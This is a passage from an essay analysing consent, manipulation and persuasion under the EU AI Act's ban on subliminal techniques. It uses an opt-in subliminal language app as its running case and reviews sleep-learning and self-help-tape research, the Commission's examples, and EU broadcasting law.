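Even if consent stops an influence from being manipulation, the influence may not be persuasion. Persuasion has to give a person something she can weigh. A smoker can willingly accept the suggestion that cigarettes taste of burnt rubber, but she can't weigh it as a reason to stop smoking.

One reply is that she acted on her reasons earlier, when she chose hypnosis. She wanted to live longer, had failed to stop by willpower and judged that hypnosis was worth trying. Her disgust the next morning came from that judgement, so it would be misleading to say that the hypnotist had bypassed it.

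This is a good reply to the charge of manipulation, but it doesn't make the suggestion a form of persuasion. A person may have good reasons for taking a sleeping pill, but we wouldn't say the pill persuaded her to sleep. If anything persuaded the smoker, it was whatever convinced her to see the hypnotist.

The reply also works better for habits than for beliefs. The smoker's disgust is useful even without evidence that cigarettes taste of rubber. But suppose a voter agrees to unseen cues that will make her more favourable to a new tax. She may have a reason for wanting the belief, perhaps to get on better with her husband, but she still has no reason to think the tax is a good idea, and her consent can't give her one.

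We therefore seem to need a third category, *consented non-rational influence*, which works without offering reasons, but which a person adopts for her own reasons and which stays within what she agreed to. Non-rational influence without manipulation is fairly ordinary. For example, a good suit can influence a job interviewer in this way.

Openly administered placebos are a possible example. In *Placebos without deception reduce self-report and neural measures of emotional distress*, participants read about the placebo effect and how it can work without deception, then received a saline nasal spray that they knew was a placebo. The spray still reduced their distress. The reading gave them a reason to expect some relief, so the method involved persuasion, but the relief was not a conclusion they had reached by weighing evidence.

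The Commission's wording leaves room for influence that is neither manipulation nor persuasion, because "not manipulative" needn't mean "persuasive". But only consent separates this category from manipulation, so a defender of the permission view can reply that it is the conversion view under another name. That is largely true, but the choice of name matters, because a company that describes its unseen cues as persuasion implies that its users can judge them.

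### Proof, expiry and harm

The choice of view affects who has to prove whether the user consented. If manipulation means influence without consent, anyone who alleges it should have to show that consent was missing, much as a prosecutor in a theft case has to show that the owner didn't agree. If consent only permits manipulation, the accuser need only show how the technique works, and the company has to show that the user consented. Under Article 5, which has no consent defence, that consent would count only as evidence of an informed decision. In practice, a court might expect the company to produce the evidence on either view, because only the company is likely to know which screen the user saw.

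A record of consent may not be enough. Dempsey holds that valid consent creates a permission, so that the act no longer wrongs the person who consented, except when whoever acts on the consent is insensitive to it. An example would be an app that played its sounds whichever button the user pressed. Some users would have pressed "yes", but the company would also have played the sounds to them if they had pressed "no".

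On the conversion view, an influence can become manipulation simply because consent has expired. If the smoker's agreement runs out at midnight and the sounds continue, an influence that wasn't manipulation at 11.59 is manipulation two minutes later, although nothing about the sounds has changed. The third category has the same problem. Keeping a borrowed car after the agreed day also changes what the borrower is doing, so this result is less absurd than it seems. On the permission view, the company was manipulating her all along and no longer has her permission. On either view it has to stop, and it can't justify the extra days by asking her to approve them later. Um argues that people can forgive a past deception but can't consent to it, because they no longer have the chance to refuse.

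The views differ most over harm. If consent means there was no manipulation, the trader who agreed to cues for boldness and lost his savings cannot complain of manipulation, however large the loss, but only of something else, such as a defective product or bad financial advice. On the permission view, his consent removes one objection and leaves the others. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, gives the example of someone who borrows a friend's car with consent. Taking it no longer violates the friend's right, but it may still be wrong overall if the trip is unimportant and the friend's family badly needs the car.

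Medical ethics supports the view that consent only permits manipulation. *The Nocebo Effect* discusses patients who might suffer a side effect merely because a doctor has told them to expect it. Doctors could offer these patients *authorised concealment*, in which the patient agrees not to hear about possible side effects that are mild and temporary. The doctor must still disclose serious or lasting risks, even to a patient who would prefer not to know. Similarly, a company that wants its users to agree to influence they won't notice should have to tell them about any serious harm the influence might do, even if they would rather not hear it.

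## Opt-in language-learning, therapy and habit-change tools, classified case by case

A company selling a subliminal language course needs to know how a regulator would classify it, even if philosophers can leave open whether consent removes manipulation or only permits it. The company's best authority is paragraph 130 of the Guidelines, where the European Commission calls such a tool "not manipulative" if it is transparent and its users freely consent. But Article 5(1)(a) covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques, and any one of them is enough to put a system at risk of the ban. The tool could therefore still be at risk even if it isn't manipulative, because the Commission describes it as using a subliminal technique.

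### What "not manipulative" leaves open

The Commission adds to the confusion by using "manipulative" in two senses. It describes subliminal techniques as one type of manipulative technique, but also lists "purposefully manipulative" techniques as a separate type. In the first, wider sense, a tool that isn't manipulative can't be subliminal either, so the example would contradict itself.

Recital 29, in the European Commission's published text, describes subliminal components as stimuli "that persons cannot perceive". The open version of the language app explains its flashes, but the explanation doesn't make them easier to see. It would stop the app from being subliminal if the word meant "not transparent", a reading that Caponecchia (2024) raises in *Voice-based virtual assistants design and European legislation*. Caponecchia searched the EU's main laws on digital services, data sharing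 and unfair selling and did not find the expression "subliminal technique". An Italian decree bans subliminal advertising in an article on advertising transparency, and Caponecchia asks whether being subliminal and not being transparent are the same thing.

Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues (2023), in *What Is a Subliminal Technique?*, compare two definitions. On the narrow one, a technique is subliminal if the person doesn't notice the stimulus. On the broad one, it is subliminal if she is likely to be unaware of the influence attempt, how it works or its effects on her. They prefer the broad definition because people can be influenced covertly by words they can read, as with a search engine's rankings. The Commission's later wording is very similar to the broad definition. Bermúdez and colleagues say that the broad definition includes everything in the narrow one, so the flashes would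 count as subliminal on both.

If so, the app must escape the ban because it fails to meet some other condition. Material distortion is a good candidate because it requires a reduced ability to make an informed decision, not just a change in behaviour. Suppose the flashes lead the learner to tap *pan* in a quiz when she would otherwise have tapped *queso*. Her choice has changed, but her ability to choose has improved, and she made an informed decision to use the flashes. In the silent version she never got to make that decision, so a regulator would find it harder to rule out distortion.

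Neither version meets the harm condition either, because learning the Spanish word for bread is unlikely to hurt anyone. The open version therefore falls outside the ban for two reasons, only one of which involves consent.

Consent matters more when an unnoticed signal could injure someone. Bermúdez and colleagues describe two examples from driving. In an experiment, faint vibrations in the seat and seatbelt signalled how much energy the car was using. Even drivers who said they hadn't been aware of the vibrations drove more economically. In a hypothetical example from the briefings for the Commission's 2021 proposal, an inaudible sound keeps a lorry driver at the wheel for longer than is healthy or safe.

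If both drivers had opted in, the first would be in much the same position as the language learner. The lorry driver's consent would be a much weaker defence, because a crash is a serious harm, other road users haven't agreed to anything, and after several extra hours he is in no state to judge whether to stop.

### Whether people learn from words they don't notice

The psychologist Anthony Greenwald found a way to produce subliminal effects reliably in waking people (University of Washington, *UW psychologists develop first reproducible method showing subliminal messages can influence behavior*, 1996). He flashed a word that people didn't notice, then gave them another word to respond to. This worked only if the second word followed within a tenth of a second and people had to answer quickly. Bermúdez and colleagues say that such effects tend to leave no trace after about a tenth of a second,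 so they would be little help to someone learning Spanish vocabulary.

Some later experiments are more encouraging. Schmidig, Ruch and Henke (2024), in *Episodic long-term memory formation during slow-wave sleep*, cite research in which invisible words left memories that lasted more than ten hours and affected people's decisions. But a beginner in Spanish has to learn what unfamiliar words mean, and these experiments often test something quite different. In *Detecting Analogies Unconsciously*, for example, researchers flashed pairs of familiar words such as "table" and "car" and asked people five minutes later whether "desk" and "bus" went together.

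Flashes are also hard to make reliably subliminal. Some people have sharper perception than others, and the same person may see a flash when alert and miss it when tired. A learner who sees it has an ordinary flashcard, which may well be the better product. In *Incidental Acquisition of Foreign Language Vocabulary through Brief Multi-Modal Exposure* (2013), Bisson, van Heuven and colleagues found that adults rapidly picked up foreign words they could see and hear alongside pictures, before anyone had asked them to learn the words.

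The most direct evidence on learning vocabulary without noticing comes from people who were asleep. In *Implicit Vocabulary Learning during Sleep Is Bound to Slow-Wave Peaks*, Züst, Ruch and colleagues (2019) played pairs of words to young German speakers during a nap. Each pair joined a made-up word, such as "tofer", to a real one, such as "Haus" (house). After the nap, according to The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2019), the researchers gave participants the made-up words and asked whether the thing each one named would fit in a shoebox. Participants answered correctly more often than chance.

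In deep sleep, the brain's activity rises and falls about once a second in slow waves. Züst and colleagues found that sleepers were more likely to retain a word pair if the second word coincided with a peak, when the brain is most active.

In two later experiments, researchers played words to people sleeping at night rather than napping. In *Learning New Vocabulary Implicitly During Sleep Transfers With Cross-Modal Generalization Into Wakefulness*, Koroma, Elbaz and colleagues (2022) first taught French speakers to connect sounds with pictures, such as a bark with a photograph of a dog. While the participants slept, the researchers played the bark together with the Japanese word for dog. In the morning, participants heard the Japanese word and chose between two pictures. Schmidig and colleagues played made-up words and their German translations at the same time, timed to the peaks of slow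 waves for half the sleepers and to the troughs for the other half. Afterwards, participants judged whether each made-up word meant an animal, a tool or a place.

| Experiment | Sleepers | Correct answers | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koroma and colleagues, words played in non-REM sleep | 22 | 59% | 50% |
| Schmidig and colleagues, words played in troughs | 15 | 39% | 33% |
| Schmidig and colleagues, words played in peaks | 15 | about 33% | 33% |

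Koroma and colleagues tested people on 16 words played during this stage of sleep, and Schmidig and colleagues played about 24 words to each person. In both studies, people gained between one and two extra correct answers each on a multiple-choice test.

The results also conflict. Züst and colleagues found that peaks helped, while Schmidig and colleagues found learning only in the troughs, although two researchers worked on both experiments. The trough group performed significantly better than chance after 36 hours but not after 12. Schmidig and colleagues argue that this was not a fluke, because participants tended to keep their earlier correct answers and add new ones. They may be right, but the group had only 15 people, so designing a product around the result would be risky.

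The learning, if real, is hard to use. Schmidig's participants had no more sense of having heard the played words than new ones. Koroma's participants were no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, whereas a separate group who learned the words awake were more confident when they were right. In Discover's *New Study Says We Can Prime Our Brains to Learn*, a researcher on the nap experiment compares the memory to a gut feeling. Such a feeling may help someone choose between two pictures, but it won't help her recall a word when she needs it.

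Playing sounds during sleep may also have drawbacks. *Sleep on it!*, an overview of sleep research, mentions an experiment in which people who had heard certain sounds while asleep were worse at learning to recognise them when awake. Koroma and colleagues excluded two of their 25 volunteers because they had trouble falling asleep with the sounds playing. The scientist interviewed in *Memories Can Be Stored During Some Unconscious Sleep States* would not rely on a tape under the pillow for a French exam, and recommends studying awake and then going to bed early.

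### The self-help tapes

Subliminal self-help tapes are a closer commercial parallel to the app, because people bought them knowing the tapes contained messages they wouldn't hear. In *Double-Blind Tests of Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes*, Greenwald, Spangenberg and colleagues (1991) tested commercial tapes that promised better memory or higher self-esteem. The 237 participants all wanted the promised effect and used the tapes for a month as the manufacturers recommended. The researchers had switched some of the labels, so some people who thought they had a memory tape were listening to a self-esteem tape, and vice versa.

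Neither kind of tape had its claimed effect. Participants' memory and self-esteem both improved somewhat whichever tape they used, which the researchers attribute to a placebo effect. More than a third of participants believed they had improved in the way the label promised.

In *Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes*, Merikle and Skanes (1992) found no evidence that the subliminal messages in weight-loss tapes worked. They recruited overweight women who believed such tapes might work and weighed them weekly for five weeks. One group listened to a manufacturer's tapes, another to placebo tapes and a third to no tapes.

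These experiments tested old tapes, and an AI system might do better by adjusting each cue to the listener. But a company that claims this needs to test it. Nothing in the tape experiments suggests that the messages were slightly too weak or that better timing would have made them work.

### Agreeing to a method that doesn't work

The Commission's example is a tool that aims to help people learn a language "better and faster". A company would struggle to promise that honestly on current evidence.

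Suppose the app falsely says that the flashes will double a learner's vocabulary, and she accepts. She understands that the app will flash words, that she won't notice them and that she can switch them off, so she is wrong only about the benefit. But she accepted because she thought faster learning was worth the subscription fee, the time and some slightly strange feelings of familiarity. The company isn't offering that exchange, so her consent isn't informed.

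A false statement doesn't always invalidate consent. If the company says that each flash lasts 15 milliseconds and it actually lasts 17, the learner's consent is still valid, because hardly anyone would decide differently if they knew. Consent can also fail without a lie. The company's founders may believe the flashes work, which makes them less blameworthy but leaves the learner just as misinformed.

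One objection is that people often give valid consent to things that fail, including surgery. But a surgeon who expects an operation to help one patient in five says so, and the patient accepts that risk. The app's company can do the same by admitting that it doesn't know whether the flashes work. A learner who is still curious to try them then gives valid consent.

A seller might also point to satisfied customers. In Deseret News' *Inaudible subliminal tapes bring intangible results, study says*, a defender of the tapes replies to a negative study by saying that most users feel they are effective. That is poor evidence, because people given tapes with switched labels reported the improvement they had read about. An app that asks learners whether its flashes are helping could likewise collect hundreds of positive reviews even if the flashes do nothing.

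Article 5(1)(a) is of little use against such a company. The Commission says that subliminal techniques must be capable of influencing behaviour, so flashes that do nothing may not count. The false promise might be a deceptive technique if the AI tutor makes it, but a wasted subscription is unlikely to be significant harm. Consumer law fits better because, as Caponecchia explains, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive treats a sales practice as misleading if it contains false information and leads consumers to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. Evidence that the flashes don't work would therefore weaken a case under the AI Act but strengthen one under consumer law.

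### Changing one fact at a time

Versions of the app are easier to classify if we assume that the flashes have at least a small effect. The first version below has a fair consent screen, honest claims, a working off switch and an equally good course for anyone who declines. Each of the others differs from the first in one way.

| Version | Does the learner know? | Can she refuse? | Kind of influence | Article 5(1)(a) |
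|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full opt-in | Yes | Yes | Consented non-rational influence | Not banned. Her decision is informed and significant harm is unlikely. |
| Disclosure only in the terms | Probably not | Only in theory | Manipulation, by the Commission's test | Not banned, because significant harm is unlikely |
| A school requires it | Yes | No | Imposed influence, close to coercion | Not banned, because significant harm is unlikely |
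| Hidden sponsor cues added | About the vocabulary, but not the sponsor | Only the vocabulary flashes | The sponsor cues are manipulation | Depends on what the sponsor sells |
| No off switch | Yes | Only at the start | Consented until she wants to stop, then imposed | Not banned, because significant harm is unlikely |
| Secret but harmless | No | No | Manipulation, by the Commission's test | Not banned, because significant harm is unlikely |

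The kind of influence varies widely between these versions, but the legal answer hardly changes. Someone who looked only at the last column might think consent made no difference.

When the disclosure appears only in the terms, a few learners will read it and know as much as anyone who saw the full consent screen. This version is still manipulative for most people, and the company can't take credit for the exceptions, because it put the disclosure where it could expect most learners to miss it.

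The school version falls between the Commission's descriptions of persuasion and manipulation. It isn't persuasion, because the pupils can't freely choose it, but they know about the flashes, and the Commission associates manipulation with a lack of awareness. Coercion is a better description if the school punishes pupils who refuse.

A school's involvement also affects whether emotion recognition is legal. The European Commission says in paragraph 255 that an app may use it to teach a language online outside an educational institution, but not if an institution requires its students to use the app. A learner at home could therefore let the app detect frustration in her face and slow down the lesson. The Commission does allow emotion recognition in role-play, such as training for actors or teachers, if the results can't affect the trainee's evaluation or certification. Unlike Article 5(1)(a),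 the ban on emotion recognition in education applies without proof of significant harm.

The harm from sponsor cues depends largely on the sponsor. If the app flashes the name of a bakery, the learner may buy a few more rolls than she otherwise would. That is manipulation, since she agreed only to vocabulary cues, but significant harm seems unlikely. If the app flashes the name of a high-interest lender to people already in debt, the ban could well apply. The Commission gives a similar example in paragraph 82, where a chatbot's advertisements use brief visual cues and inaudible sounds to push people into significantly harmful financial decisions.

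The learner's earlier consent may also help hide the sponsor cues. If she notices that she has become oddly fond of one bakery, she may attribute it to the vocabulary flashes, which she was told might make some words feel familiar.

Without an off switch, she can still delete the app, but she would lose the course too. An app that played words during sleep would have a similar problem even with a switch, because nobody can press it while asleep. She would have to set limits before going to bed, such as a timer and a maximum volume, and check a recording in the morning. Companies might also be tempted to hide advertising in what people hear while asleep. The scientist interviewed about the nap experiment says that people who fall asleep in front of television commercials could remember some of what they hear without ever knowing it.

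Law and ethics differ most on the secret but harmless version. The learner may pick up a few words and lose nothing she can measure, but the company has still decided for her that a process she doesn't notice should act on her memory. The company's excuse is also unusually weak, because the flashes would probably work just as well if she knew about them, so it could have asked for her consent.

### The Commission's other examples

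In paragraphs 128 to 134, the Commission gives several more examples that it places outside the ban or describes as persuasion, though not all for the same reason.

| Example | What people know or agree to | Main reason the Commission gives |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised recommendations | How the system works, with preferences and controls they can set | Openness and control |
| Emotion analysis to improve customer support | That the system is analysing their emotions | Openness and a shared interest |
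| Subliminal language tool | The technique, which they freely accept | Awareness and consent |
| Subliminal techniques in psychological treatment | The patient or a legal representative explicitly consents | Consent, together with medical law and standards |
| Chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking | Not stated | Discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it |
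| Music recommendations based on emotion recognition | Not stated | Listeners are unlikely to suffer significant harm |
| Human-like companion that keeps users engaged | Not stated | Serious harm and unhealthy dependency are unlikely |
| Fake phishing messages for security training | Employees are unaware of the manipulation | The effect is temporary and useful, without significant harm |

The first four examples depend at least partly on what people know or agree to, while the other four depend on harm. If the music platform's choice of songs started to make vulnerable listeners seriously depressed, the platform would lose its defence and would have no record showing that its users were informed. A provider that had openly explained its recommendations could at least argue that its users had made informed decisions, even if the recommendations turned out to be harmful.

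The Commission's two emotion-reading examples are less clear-cut than it makes them sound. In the acceptable one, customers know that the system is analysing their emotions, but the Commission doesn't say whether they agreed to this or could decline. In the unacceptable one, an advertiser secretly times its more expensive offers to people's moods.

If the advertiser adds the notice that Article 50 now requires and changes nothing else, it moves closer to the Commission's acceptable example without treating anyone better. The notice alone therefore shouldn't be enough to make the advertising count as persuasion.

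One of the European Commission's examples is a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to steer people towards healthier lives and away from habits such as smoking. The Commission does not say whether users know about these techniques or have agreed to them. It says only that there are "no hidden attempts to influence decision-making beyond promoting healthy habits", so it seems to accept hidden attempts to promote healthy habits.

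Whether the chatbot is manipulating users depends largely on what they wanted from it. A woman who asks it to help her stop smoking and accepts the subliminal sounds is in much the same position as a smoker who goes to a hypnotist. A man who wanted only a meal plan but receives the same sounds is being manipulated for his own good. Under the Commission's reasoning about harm, the chatbot would be allowed in both cases.

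The Commission also calls this chatbot "therapeutic", although its example of psychological treatment two paragraphs earlier includes explicit consent as a condition of use. A company could therefore face a stricter standard for presenting its chatbot as medical treatment than as a lifestyle aid, even if the sounds were identical. The difference makes some sense because patients are often ill and trust their doctors, but many people who use a "therapeutic" chatbot to quit smoking will trust it in the same way. A company would be wise to get consent whatever it calls the product.

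The Commission's weighing of benefits also depends on the chatbot working. The Commission accepts some physical discomfort and stress because the long-term health benefits outweigh them. If the subliminal sounds add nothing, as with the weight-loss tapes, those benefits come from the ordinary advice, and the company has no reason to include the sounds.

A health chatbot that causes serious harm can be banned even if its provider meant well. In paragraph 84, the Commission describes a well-being chatbot, intended to encourage healthy living, that exploits some users' vulnerabilities and leads them to exercise excessively without rest or water, at the risk of a heart attack. The ban would apply if the provider had not taken appropriate steps to prevent this. The chatbot need not use subliminal techniques. Its users might read and accept all of its advice, and the Commission does not suggest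 that their willingness would exempt it from the ban.

### Subliminal advertising on television

EU broadcasting law is much simpler. Article 9 of the European Union's *Audiovisual Media Services Directive* (2010) requires member states to ensure that audiovisual commercial communications "shall not use subliminal techniques". The ban has no exception for viewers who consent, and it applies whether or not the technique worked, impaired anyone's decision or caused harm. The European Union lists the directive, with later amendments, as still in force.

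The directive also covers on-demand services, and it has no exception for consent. A streaming company could, for example, offer a cheaper subscription to people who agree to subliminal advertisements, explain the technique clearly, name the advertisers and let subscribers change their minds at any time. By the Commission's reasoning about the language tool, this might not be manipulation, but it would still break the directive's rule on advertising.

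There are decent reasons for such a strict rule. A traditional broadcaster can't ask everyone in the room for permission, and a child may walk in halfway through the programme. That argument is weaker for a streaming service with individual accounts, but two others still apply. Few people want an advertisement to influence them without their noticing, whereas a language learner may want the flashes for her own purposes. The rule is also much easier to enforce, because an inspector who finds the hidden frame doesn't have to interview viewers, examine a consent screen or trace anyone's losses back to the advertisement.

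Radel-Cormann (2025), in *Prohibited AI practices*, points out that the Commission connects the two sets of rules. Its main example of a visual subliminal message under the AI Act is an image or text flashed during a video, a technique that media law has traditionally prohibited in advertising. But the directive's rule concerns commercial communications, so it would not cover the word *pan* flashed over a loaf of bread in a televised Spanish lesson, though it would cover a bakery's name that the channel flashed because the bakery had paid for it.

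The same could be true of the language app if its lessons are videos and its company counts as a media service provider. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Audiovisual commercial communications* notes that the directive also has specific advertising rules for video-sharing platforms. If an app does fall under the rule, adding another box to the consent screen would not make its sponsor cues lawful, even if the wording were clear and the bread rolls harmless.

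The AI Act's ban on manipulation doesn't mention consent, but its new ban on non-consensual intimate images, in the same article, does. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the wording: the ban applies unless there is "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" from the person depicted. A claimant could argue that the difference is deliberate and that courts shouldn't read a consent defence into the manipulation ban.

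The argument is reasonable but not decisive. The legislators wrote the two provisions at different times, and the lack of consent is what makes an intimate image abusive. The ban on manipulation already requires that a practice impair an informed decision, which partly serves the same purpose as a consent condition. The Commission has not yet compared the two provisions in its guidance because the February 2025 Guidelines do not cover the prohibitions added in 2026, as Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, points out.
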